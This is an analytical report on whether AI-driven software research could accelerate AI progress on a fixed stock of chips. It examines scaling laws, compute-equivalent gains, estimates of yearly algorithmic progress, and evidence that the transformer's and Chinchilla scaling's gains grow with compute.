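# Scale-dependent algorithmic innovations and the case against software-only acceleration of AI

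## Software-only acceleration and how algorithmic gains are measured

AI companies can improve their models by using more computing power for training, which takes more chips. They can also find better software, which includes model designs, training procedures and data that get more out of the chips they have. Software-only acceleration is a possible future in which AI progress speeds up because AI systems do the software research themselves, while the stock of chips stays fixed. Better software would make the systems better at research, and their research would improve the software again. In the extreme form, called a software intelligence explosion, AI software would become many times more efficient within months or a few years.

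Predictions of software-only acceleration start from how fast software has improved so far, which most published estimates put at several-fold a year. But some innovations save more computing power in larger training runs, and training runs grew about a million-fold over the period covered by the best-known estimate. If much of the measured progress came from that growth, progress may slow when training runs stop growing, even with many more researchers at work.

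### Training compute, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

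Loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token, and lower is better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes it as a measure of how well a model can compress the information in text. He notes that researchers use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from raw text. Loss is a good measure of pretraining but an incomplete measure of what a finished model can do, because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet) had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability.

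As models and datasets grow, loss falls in a regular way, and a scaling law is a fitted formula for that regularity. Hoffmann and colleagues published an influential one in 2022, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, took as their starting point:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss and E is the part of it that no amount of scaling removes. The other two terms are the errors from having a finite model and a finite dataset. The scaling exponents α and β determine how fast those errors shrink. If α were 0.3, ten times as many parameters would halve the error from the finite model. Because loss responds to multiples of size, researchers also express software improvements as multiples of compute.

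Before committing to a large final training run, a company's researchers test ideas in many other runs, most of them far smaller. The computing power these runs use is called experiment compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes research labour and experiment compute as inputs that depend on each other, because researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and compute is useful only if researchers have experiments worth running. A fixed stock of chips therefore limits both the size of the final run and the number and size of the experiments before it.

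### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

The compute-equivalent gain of a new training method is how many times more training compute an older reference algorithm needs to reach the same loss. If the reference algorithm needs 10^21 FLOP and the new method needs 2.5 × 10^20, the gain is 4. A different reference algorithm will generally give a different gain.

Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by the gain. A developer who spends 10^21 FLOP on the new method has an effective compute of 4 × 10^21 FLOP, the amount the old method would have needed to do as well. On a graph of capability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, the new method shifts the whole curve left by a factor of 4. Successive gains multiply if the innovations do not interfere with each other, so a further innovation with a gain of 3 over the new method would bring the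 total gain over the original reference to 12.

Converting a gain into effective compute assumes that the gain stays the same as runs get larger. In the example, the old method needed 10^21 FLOP to reach a particular loss, and the new method needed 2.5 × 10^20. With 10^21 FLOP, the new method reaches a lower loss, but nobody in the example has measured how much compute the old method would need to match it. The old method would need 4 × 10^21 FLOP only if the gain were still fourfold at that lower loss.

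### Why the question assumes a fixed stock of chips

The expectation of software-only acceleration rests on a feedback loop. Once AI systems can do AI research, an essay on software progress in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI explains, their work makes the next systems smarter or more numerous, and these then do more research. (They become more numerous when software cuts the cost of running a trained model, which is a separate matter from the cost of training one.)

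Part of this loop already exists. METR, an independent evaluator with access to internal data, reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was developing its models about twice as quickly as a year earlier, although the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI. Tadepalli puts that share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more experiment compute as well. On either account, the supply of chips was not fixed, so the speed-up is only indirect evidence about what would happen if it were. Faster coding also does not produce an equal speed-up in AI progress. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from 2026, put the speed-up of engineering at 1.6 times and that of AI progress overall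 at only 1.15 to 1.2 times.

Holding hardware fixed is partly a simplification, since companies would keep buying chips during an acceleration. But new chips need factories, power and construction, whereas companies can deploy software improvements in existing data centres almost at once. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, treats compute as roughly constant on the grounds that it would grow very slowly compared with algorithmic progress. The assumption also isolates the disputed question of whether better software alone could sustain the loop.

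Many models of software-only acceleration depend on a single number, r, which captures how steeply the returns to software research diminish. Doubling all the research effort done so far multiplies software efficiency by 2^r, so efficiency also doubles if r = 1. Suppose AI does all the research on fixed chips, and the rate of research is proportional to software efficiency. With r = 1, each doubling of total effort also doubles the rate at which effort accumulates, so the next doubling takes as long as the last. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and growth runs away. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer, and the acceleration dies out.

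Davidson explains that a common way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. For illustration, if inputs and efficiency both triple every year, r is 1. If efficiency instead grows sixfold, r is about 1.6 (the logarithm of 6 over the logarithm of 3), well inside the range where growth runs away. According to the essay from Epoch AI, estimates in the literature fall on both sides of 1, and they rely on a figure of about 3 for yearly software progress. It therefore matters a great deal how researchers arrived at that figure and at the higher ones that followed.

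### Three estimates of yearly progress

The figure of 3 comes from the 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues and is now a historical estimate, since its data end in 2023. They combined published results on three standard text collections (WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank) with evaluations of their own. This gave them 231 models, dating from 2012 onwards, for which they knew the loss, date, number of parameters and amount of training data. They then fitted the scaling law above, but replaced the actual N and D with effective amounts that grow exponentially with the year of publication, so that a newer model behaves as if it were larger and had been trained on more text than an older one of the same size. Since compute is proportional to N times D, the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. In the preferred version of the formula, the compute needed to reach a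 given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a factor of about 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3.

Extended from 2014 to 2023, this trend amounts to a gain of about 22,000 times. Actual training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, which would make effective compute some 22 billion times larger. Ho and colleagues warned that the extrapolation neglects how innovations depend on scale, and they observed no gain of even 10,000 times in their data. They also could not separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training text, which is one reason to speak of software progress. The statistical uncertainty is larger than the original interval suggests, since Epoch AI's interval with updated data is 1.5 to 64 times a year.

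Loss on old text collections leaves out much of what people now use models for, and individual benchmarks (standard tests of ability) soon become too easy to separate good models from better ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one capability number per model. They then related capability to training compute F by a straight line:

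capability = k log F + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the software. Estimating k requires groups of models that share their software and differ only in compute. Only the Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, with four models each, had enough data, and their average slope was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

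Twelve models are a small sample for estimating the slope, which is used as an exponent, so small errors in it can greatly change the estimated yearly gain. The slope from Llama 2 gives a gain of 4x per year, and the slope from Llama 3.1 gives 20x. The full range of estimates is 1x (no progress) to 50x.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, measured how fast the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls after a model first reaches it. He calls this catch-up progress, as distinct from progress at the frontier. For models released between 2023 and 2025, he used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and scores on an index that averages ten benchmarks. At each of a series of score thresholds, he fitted a trend line to the models that had set a new record for least compute. The median decline across these lines was 16-fold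 a year. The mean, using weights Scher chose by judgement, was 57-fold, which is rounded to 60 in the title.

Most of the gap between 16 and 57 comes from one threshold, at 45 points, where the line falls almost 30,000-fold a year. Without it, the weighted mean drops to about 25. The line starts with Grok 3, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same threshold with far less estimated compute. Scher concedes that nobody invented a tenfold saving in that week, although the line stays very steep even without Grok 3. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that the results were driven by Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, both reputedly trained wastefully. Scher reran the analysis without them and got 16 and 44, and Shah withdrew the objection. He still thought the method gave too high a figure, partly because newer models are more likely to be tuned to benchmarks and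 to spend extra compute while answering. Scher's overall guess is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

Even if 20 is right for catching up, it is probably the wrong number for a forecast of software-only acceleration. A developer who is catching up can train a new model on the output of a better one. This makes an old level of capability much easier to reach, but it helps far less in building the best model in the world. The essay from Epoch AI guesses 10 times a year for all of training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and calls the evidence behind that guess shoddy.

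### One gain for every scale

Each of these estimates reduces a year of progress to a single multiple. This is valid if software progress is scale-independent, meaning that the compute-equivalent gain is the same at every level of training compute. In the 2024 formula, each year multiplies the effective N and D by fixed factors and leaves the exponents α and β unchanged, so software from a given year saves the same share of compute on a run of 10^18 FLOP as on a run of 10^24, and the curves for successive years are parallel. Ho and colleagues also tried three variants that treat the exponents differently, including by letting them change over time. These predicted held-out results about as well as the preferred version, so the data were compatible with scale-independence but gave little reason to believe it.

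The Rosetta Stone paper makes the same assumption by holding k constant. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that savings might accumulate faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, and that they lacked the data to find out. Scher fits no formula that links compute to capability, but he averages over low and high thresholds as if they shared one rate. Each line he used has only three to eight record-setting models, so a dependence on scale would be hard to see. All three estimates also use models that companies happened to build, so they are open to selection bias if better software and bigger training runs tend to go together.

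There is some reason to suspect that the assumption fails. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At 10 times a year, software would have become about a million times more efficient over that period, yet the Epoch AI essay remarks that the two models do not look that different as algorithms. Better data may explain part of the gap, and the choice of reference algorithm may explain another part. If a single innovation gains more and more over an old reference as compute grows, measurements against that reference will improve every year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes how easily one could mistake this for a steady arrival of further innovations. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that something like this happened, with two innovations behind most of the measured gain between 2017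 and 2023. The yearly estimates cannot settle whether progress came from a stream of new ideas or from scaling up a few old ones, and only progress from new ideas would continue on a fixed stock of chips.

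## What it means for a gain to depend on scale

Suppose an innovation saves half the compute in a small training run and 90% in a large one. Its compute-equivalent gain is 2 at the small scale and 10 at the large scale, so no single number describes it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* therefore treats the gain as a function of training compute, f(C). If the old method reaches a certain loss with compute C, the new method reaches the same loss with C/f(C).

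### Deriving the gain from two scaling laws

Suppose that for both methods the part of the loss above the irreducible minimum E falls as a power of training compute. With compute C, the old method then has a loss of E + a C^(-α), and the new method has a loss of E + b C^(-β). To find the gain, set the old method's loss at C equal to the new method's loss at C/f, and solve for f:

a C^(-α) = b (C/f)^(-β)

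f^β = (a/b) C^(β-α)

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) C^(1-α/β)

The constants a and b set the level of the gain, and the scaling exponents α and β determine whether it changes with compute. If α and β are equal, C cancels and the gain is constant. The gain grows with compute if β is larger than α and shrinks if β is smaller.

With α = 0.08 and β = 0.10, the gain is proportional to C^0.2, so it grows tenfold for every 100,000-fold rise in the old method's compute. Suppose the two methods do equally well at 10^15 FLOP, which happens if a is about half of b. The gain is then 10 when the old method uses 10^20 FLOP and 100 when it uses 10^25 FLOP. The new method matches those two runs with 10^19 and 10^23 FLOP, so the gain grows tenfold for every 10,000-fold rise in the new method's compute.

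Small errors in the exponents greatly change the estimated gain when it is extrapolated this far. If α were 0.09 instead of 0.08, the gain would be proportional to C^0.1, and at 10^25 FLOP it would be 10 instead of 100.

The same reasoning applies to the straight line that Ho and colleagues used to relate benchmark capability to the logarithm of compute. Software that raises the line without changing its slope gives a constant gain, while steepening the slope from k₁ to k₂ gives a gain proportional to C^(1-k₁/k₂), so the slopes play the same role as the exponents.

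The derivation assumes that both methods have the same irreducible loss. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* assumes this because it treats the minimum as a property of the text, not of the model. If the old method instead levelled off at a higher loss than the new one could reach, no amount of compute would let it match the new method, and the gain would have no finite value. Not every gain follows a simple power law. The move from "Kaplan" to "Chinchilla" scaling changed how developers divided compute between model size and training text, and the paper's formula gives a gain that first falls towards 1 and then grows as scale increases.

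### Four shapes

The table gives a hypothetical innovation for each of four shapes that f(C) can take.

| Shape | α | β | Gain at 10^15 FLOP | Gain at 10^20 FLOP | Gain at 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Growing | 0.08 | 0.10 | 3 | 30 | 300 |
| Crossover | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Shrinking | 0.088 | 0.08 | 4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

Forethought points out that if developers knew in advance that a gain was constant, they would need to test it at only one scale. In practice, they have to test at several scales to learn that it is constant.

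The growing gain and the crossover have the same exponents and differ only in the constants a and b. Any gain that grows as a power of compute is below 1 at a small enough scale, so whether an innovation counts as a crossover depends on the smallest runs researchers would make. The difference matters for discovery because a researcher who tests the crossover innovation at 10^15 FLOP will find that it wastes nine tenths of the compute.

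Some of the literature divides innovations differently. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) calls an innovation compute-dependent if it helps little, or does harm, at a baseline level of compute but helps a lot at a higher level. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, by co-author Josephson (2025), counts an innovation as compute-independent if its benefits appear at small scales and "continue or accelerate" as scale increases. By Josephson's definition, the growing gain in the table would be compute-independent, even though most of its value comes from scale. The definition also fits badly with his main example of a compute-dependent innovation, the transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models). *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the transformer already had a several-fold advantage over the older LSTM design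 at about 10^15 FLOP. In this report's terms, the transformer's gain is scale-dependent because it grows with scale, whether or not it is visible in small runs.

Sanderson and colleagues also measured two changes to attention, the part of a model that relates each word to the others. The gains were well below 1 in a model with about 50 million parameters and just below 1 in one with about 110 million. They could rise above 1 in larger models or level off at 1.

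Some gains also shrink in practice. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) found that removing low-quality web text helps when compute is scarce but hurts when it is plentiful. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) compared optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. One family's advantage over the standard optimizer fell from 1.4 times to 1.1 times as models grew from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters.

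How a gain appears to change with scale can also depend on how well researchers tuned each method at each model size. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that the advantage of the same family of optimizers holds steady when settings such as the learning rate are properly adapted to model size. A constant gain will seem to shrink if researchers tune the new method less well as models get larger, and will seem to grow if they tune the old method less well.

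### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Discussions of scale-dependence often conflate four claims about an innovation: that it pays off more at large scale, that it is invisible in small experiments, that researchers discovered it in large experiments, and that it needs many chips at once. Josephson, for example, writes that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Yet the paper he co-wrote explains that "compute-dependent" refers to the scale at which an innovation's main benefits appear, and that researchers may often first identify such innovations in smaller experiments.

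Greater payoff at scale, invisibility in small experiments and discovery at large scale do not imply one another, as three hypothetical innovations show:

- A student with a single chip finds a model design whose gain is 3 at 10^16 FLOP and 30 at 10^21 FLOP. It pays off more at scale, but small experiments revealed it and nobody needed a large one.
- Engineers who are repairing a company's largest training run come across a setting that saves 20% of the compute. Later tests show the same saving at every size. The discovery took place at large scale, but the setting pays off no more there, and a small laboratory could have found it.
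- A mathematical argument predicts that a new optimizer saves 2% of the compute at every scale. Small runs differ by more than that from one repetition to the next, so they show nothing, and developers adopt the optimizer on the strength of the theory. It is invisible in small experiments, although its gain is constant and no large experiment led to it.

An innovation can be "invisible" in each small experiment alone, or even in the trend across several. Suppose the gain of a crossover innovation is 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 in three successively larger experiments, all of them small. Each comparison alone counts against the innovation, but the trend suggests that it will eventually win. A commenter on the forum version of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* argued that the key question is whether mostly small experiments can find improvements that work at large scale, rather than whether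 the improvements work equally well at small scale. Careful analysis of trends could in principle predict a large gain from small or even negative ones. The discovery argument therefore requires innovations whose large-scale gains can't be predicted from trends either.

An experiment can need many chips but little total computation, because a large cluster can run a very short test. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated both the total operations and the hardware speed behind a set of innovations. The experiments for ZeRO, a method for dividing the memory needed for training among many chips, took a negligible number of operations but ran on hardware capable of 50,000 trillion operations a second. The original transformer experiments took about 4 × 10^19 operations on an eight-chip machine nearly 600 times slower. Researchers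 can validate a method that carries out the same mathematics more efficiently without a full training run, because the trained model would be the same.

A company with a large, fixed stock of chips can already test methods like ZeRO. These methods do not reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given loss, so their compute-equivalent gain is 1, but they can make the same chips do more work per hour. The chips' top speed limits this benefit, so a developer whose chips run at 40% of that speed can gain at most a factor of 2.5.

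### The argument in four premises

In its fullest form, the case against software-only acceleration has four premises:

1. Most past gains in training efficiency came from innovations whose payoff grows with compute.
2. When compute is fixed, this source of gains stops growing.
3. Small experiments cannot reveal such innovations.
4. Extra AI labour cannot replace large experiments.

Premises 1 and 2 form the payoff argument, which concludes that past rates of progress overstate what research alone can achieve on fixed chips. Premises 3 and 4 form the discovery argument, which concludes that AI researchers on fixed chips could not run the large experiments needed to find new innovations. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* contains both arguments, since it describes limits on compute as an obstacle both to realising gains and to discovering them.

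Premise 1 of the payoff argument is an empirical claim about the past. For innovations already in use, premise 2 follows from the definition of f(C), because if C stays the same, so does f(C). In the earlier example, the gain grows as the fourth root of the new method's compute. If training compute rises fourfold a year, the gain over the old method rises by a factor of about 1.4 a year without any new ideas. When compute stops growing, the developer keeps the gain already achieved, but the gain stops growing.

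This lowers the estimate of r, the measure of returns to software research. In the earlier case, efficiency grew sixfold a year and r was about 1.6. If half of that growth, on a logarithmic scale, came from larger training runs, research would account for a factor of only about 2.4 a year, and r would be about 0.8, too low for runaway growth. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, existing models of a software intelligence explosion leave out this contribution from training compute and so may heavily overstate the importance of research.

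The payoff argument applies less to innovations that nobody has found yet. A new scale-dependent innovation would immediately deliver its full gain at the current scale, even if compute never grew again. Forethought notes that an innovation worth a factor of 3 today might be worth a factor of 100 if discovered later, when training runs are larger. It also suggests that larger runs make new kinds of innovation available, so an acceleration starting from runs of 10^32 FLOP might yield many algorithms that are out of reach at 10^27.

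This possibility helps explain why readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same evidence. In the comments on a forum post about *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, one reader concluded that a software-only explosion was unlikely or would be quite slow. Another replied that if two changes in scaling produced 91% of the progress, nobody knows what a third would do. The first conclusion is the better guide to how fast existing innovations will improve. A third change of that size is possible, but two cases are too few to estimate how often such changes occur.

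**The discovery argument.** Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, provide a formula that makes this argument more precise. The number of near-frontier experiments a company can run is

E = x K_res / K_tra

Here E is the number of experiments, not the irreducible loss. K_res is experiment compute, K_tra is the compute for training frontier models, and x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If K_res equals K_tra and only full-size runs are informative, x is 1 and the company can run one experiment. If runs a thousandth of that size are just as informative, x is 1,000. More efficient algorithms do not raise the ratio of K_res to K_tra, because they improve experiments and final training runs in the same proportion.

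Premise 3 amounts to the claim that x is small for the innovations that matter. Small experiments can make a good innovation look bad or a bad one look promising. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. His remark supports running large tests, but it does not show that small experiments miss the best ideas.

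Premise 4 is that research labour and near-frontier experiments are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other. If so, adding AI researchers can't raise the rate of progress past some limit. Skill at extrapolation raises that limit, but Whitfill and Wu point out that a constant level of skill (a constant x) does not change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

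The discovery argument needs both of its premises. It fails if small experiments are enough, or if AI researchers can replace large experiments with theory or better experimental design.

**Either argument can hold without the other.** If small experiments reveal every useful innovation, and AI systems find new ones much faster than people do, the discovery argument fails. But forecasts based on past gains would still overstate research's contribution if most of those gains came from larger training runs. Now suppose that every innovation gives a gain of 1.1 at any scale, but only near-frontier experiments can distinguish good ideas from bad. Then none of the past progress came from gains that grow with scale, but extra AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would still have to wait for the few large experiments those chips could run.

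The two arguments also interact when they are tested against history. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives as its main reply to the discovery argument that, if it were right, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the previous ten years, but did not. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute in that period, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell. This reply is much weaker if the payoff argument is correct, because larger runs could have kept measured progress steady by increasing the gains from old innovations, even while the discovery of new ones slowed.

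## The transformer and the evidence that its advantage grows with compute

Premise 1 of the payoff argument is that most past gains in training efficiency came from innovations whose payoff grows with compute. The evidence comes mainly from one comparison, between transformers and the LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) they replaced, which were the best language models before 2017. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured the transformer's advantage in small models, found that it grew with model size, and extrapolated it to the far larger training runs of 2023.

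### How the two designs process text

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and, after each token, updates a fixed-size memory, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Learned "gates" control what the network erases from this memory, what it adds and what it uses for the next prediction. To use a name from 500 tokens ago, the network must have kept it through 500 updates while storing information from later tokens in the same limited space.

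A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for every token in its context, the stretch of text it can use at once. Its attention layers compare each position with all the earlier ones and copy information directly from those that matter, so they can retrieve a name from 500 tokens ago in one step. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the context length. During training, a transformer can also process all positions of a text in parallel, whereas an LSTM has to process them in order. This makes transformers much faster to train on modern chips, but the compute-equivalent gain excludes that benefit because it measures operations, not time.

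The difference plausibly matters more in larger models. A very small model is still learning which words are common and which tend to follow which. These patterns depend on the last few tokens, and an LSTM can learn them almost as well as a transformer can. A larger model has already learned them, so it can lower its loss further only by using information from farther back. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) attributes transformers' better scaling to long contexts, citing *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020).

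### Removing improvements from a small transformer

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* began with ablations of a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The researchers replaced one component at a time with an older counterpart and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3, which every variant could reach. They retuned the learning rate (the size of the adjustments made during training) for each variant. A run of this size takes less than 2 × 10^15 FLOP.

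Most of the changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. In the first version of the paper, the largest of these gains came from replacing stochastic gradient descent with the AdamW optimizer and from normalizing the numbers inside the network before each layer instead of after it. Each reduced compute by a factor of 1.87. A newer way of encoding the positions of words reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (the simple non-linear step inside each layer) by 1.17. Changing how the learning rate falls during training made less than a 5% difference. The papers that introduced such improvements generally reported larger savings than later papers that used them as baselines.

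All the changes together, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, also gave a gain of only 7.9 times, much less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains. The researchers compare measuring each gain separately to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The old engine would do worse there than it did in the Model T because the modern car's other parts are not designed for it, so the test exaggerates how much the new engine contributed. Two improvements may also fix the same problem. If either of two changes can keep training stable, removing one from a model that depends on it may hurt performance substantially, but adding the second to a model that already has the first helps little.

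Multiplying published gains therefore overestimates past progress. For improvements they could not test, the researchers took rough values from the literature: factors of 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token), 3 for better datasets and about 1.6 for better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post about the paper, suggests that the last figure comes from an unrealistic comparison, in which a tokenizer built for English handles many languages. Even with all three included, the total gain is less than 100-fold, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated about 22,000-fold. Either that estimate was far too high or some of the gains are much larger in larger models.

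### The widening gap between LSTM and transformer

The researchers trained three designs at a range of sizes: the modern transformer, an early transformer with four components reverted to roughly their 2017 form, and a plain one-layer LSTM. The transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters. The researchers trained all the models on the same collection of web text, with 40 tokens per parameter, and tuned the learning rate with equal effort for each design. The largest transformer run took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP.

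For each design, they then took the lowest loss any model had reached at each level of compute. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the points from 10^16 FLOP upwards. The scaling exponents were 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the early transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The gap widens because the LSTM has a smaller scaling exponent. Going from 5.3 to 4.4 cuts the reducible part of the loss from 3.4 to 2.5, a factor of 1.36. This requires 1.36^(1/0.093), or about 27 times as much compute for the transformer, and 1.36^(1/0.067), or about 98 times as much for the LSTM. The gap therefore grows by a factor of 98/27, or 3.6, from 7.9 to about 29.

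If the two curves continue in the same way, the gain grows by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. The paper extrapolates a gain of about 77 at the compute of typical notable models in 2017, when the transformer appeared. According to the paper, Sanderson and colleagues had estimated a gain of 20 to 50 at around 10^19 FLOP, which is somewhat lower but of the same order of magnitude.

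The early and modern transformers, by contrast, have nearly the same exponent. Even if the difference between 0.089 and 0.093 is real, it would add only a factor of about 1.6 between the largest run in the study and the compute of 2023. The researchers treat the difference as zero, so they count post-2017 improvements to the transformer as scale-independent. They also found that the choice of optimizer had little effect on the exponent.

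### Dividing compute between model size and data

The other scale-dependent innovation in the paper concerns how developers divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text, and leaves the transformer itself unchanged. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, and the amount of data only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer following this rule would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text.

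Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2022 with larger models and found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate, so that each rises about 3.2-fold when compute rises tenfold. Researchers call this Chinchilla scaling, after the model the team trained to demonstrate it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that, by this standard, GPT-3 and other large models of the time had been trained on too little text for their size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites later work that traced the mistake in the original analysis to its use of small models, its omission of some parameters from the count, and its use of the same warm-up period at the start of training for every model.

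The researchers calculated the value of the correction instead of measuring it. They took the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues as the truth:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

They then calculated the loss a developer would get by following the older rule. With 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, that rule prescribes a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. The error from finite model size is 0.09 and the error from finite data is 0.43, so most of the compute has gone into reducing the smaller error. The formula's optimum is about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens, with errors of 0.19 and 0.24, which lowers the total error from 0.53 to 0.43. A developer who divides compute optimally can reach the older rule's loss with 3.7 times less compute.

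At other scales, the same calculation gives gains of about 2.6 at 10^16 FLOP, 1.0 at 10^19 and 18 at 10^24. The older rule makes models too small at low compute and too large at high compute, but is right near 10^19 FLOP. Some of the gain at low compute is probably an artefact, because the formula counts the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which make up much of a very small model, while Kaplan and colleagues left them out.

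This dip explains why the correction is not a simple change of exponent. Under the older rule, the error from model size falls as C^(-0.25) and the error from data as C^(-0.076). The model-size term dominates in small runs and the data term in large ones, so their sum follows no single power law. One exponent describes the curve only from about 10^23 FLOP, where the data term is dominant enough. When compute is divided correctly between model size and data, the exponent is about 0.154 throughout, and above 10^23 FLOP the gain grows roughly as the square root of compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake lasted until 2022 partly because it did little harm until developers' runs became very large.

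However, developers did not follow the older rule exactly. Kaplan and colleagues noted that researchers usually trained smaller models for longer than the rule advised. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Under the rule, the same compute would have gone to about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. By the paper's formula, the correction yields a gain of about 11 times for a model trained by the rule at that scale, but only about 3 times for GPT-3 as OpenAI trained it.

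### Adding up the gains

The researchers combined these results to estimate total progress between 2012 and 2023. For 2023 they used a training compute of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which lies on a trend line through Epoch AI's list of notable models. The largest runs that year used far more. At this scale, moving from an LSTM to a transformer trained by the older rule gives a 352-fold gain, and the Chinchilla correction adds a further factor of 3.7. The constant gains, including the assumed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts, combine to only about 2.6. Multiplying these factors gives a total gain of 3,360 times.

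These are revised figures. The total was 6,930 in the first version, from November 2025, and in the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, so the lower total seems to be a later correction.

| Compute-equivalent gain | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| All tested changes together, at a loss of 5.3 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| Product of the separate gains | 16.7 | 21.7 |
| LSTM to modern transformer, at a loss of 4.4 | 26 | 29 |
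| LSTM to transformer, extrapolated to 2017 | 91 | 77 |
| LSTM to transformer under the older rule, 2023 | 725 | 352 |
| Chinchilla correction, 2023 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Constant gains, 2023 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Total, 2023 | 6,930 | 3,360 |

In the revision, the gap between LSTM and transformer is larger than in the original for the small models the researchers trained, but only half as large at 2023 levels of compute. The revised gap therefore grows more slowly with compute, and this alone was enough to halve the total.

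Because gains multiply, the paper compares their logarithms. On that scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total, the Chinchilla correction for 16% and everything else for 12%. Scale-dependent innovations therefore make up 88% of the gain, close to the 89% in the first version. An error in the Chinchilla figure would hardly change this share, because the researchers measured the transformer with a good allocation of compute and then divided out the value of the correction. A smaller correction would mean a larger gain for the transformer and the same total.

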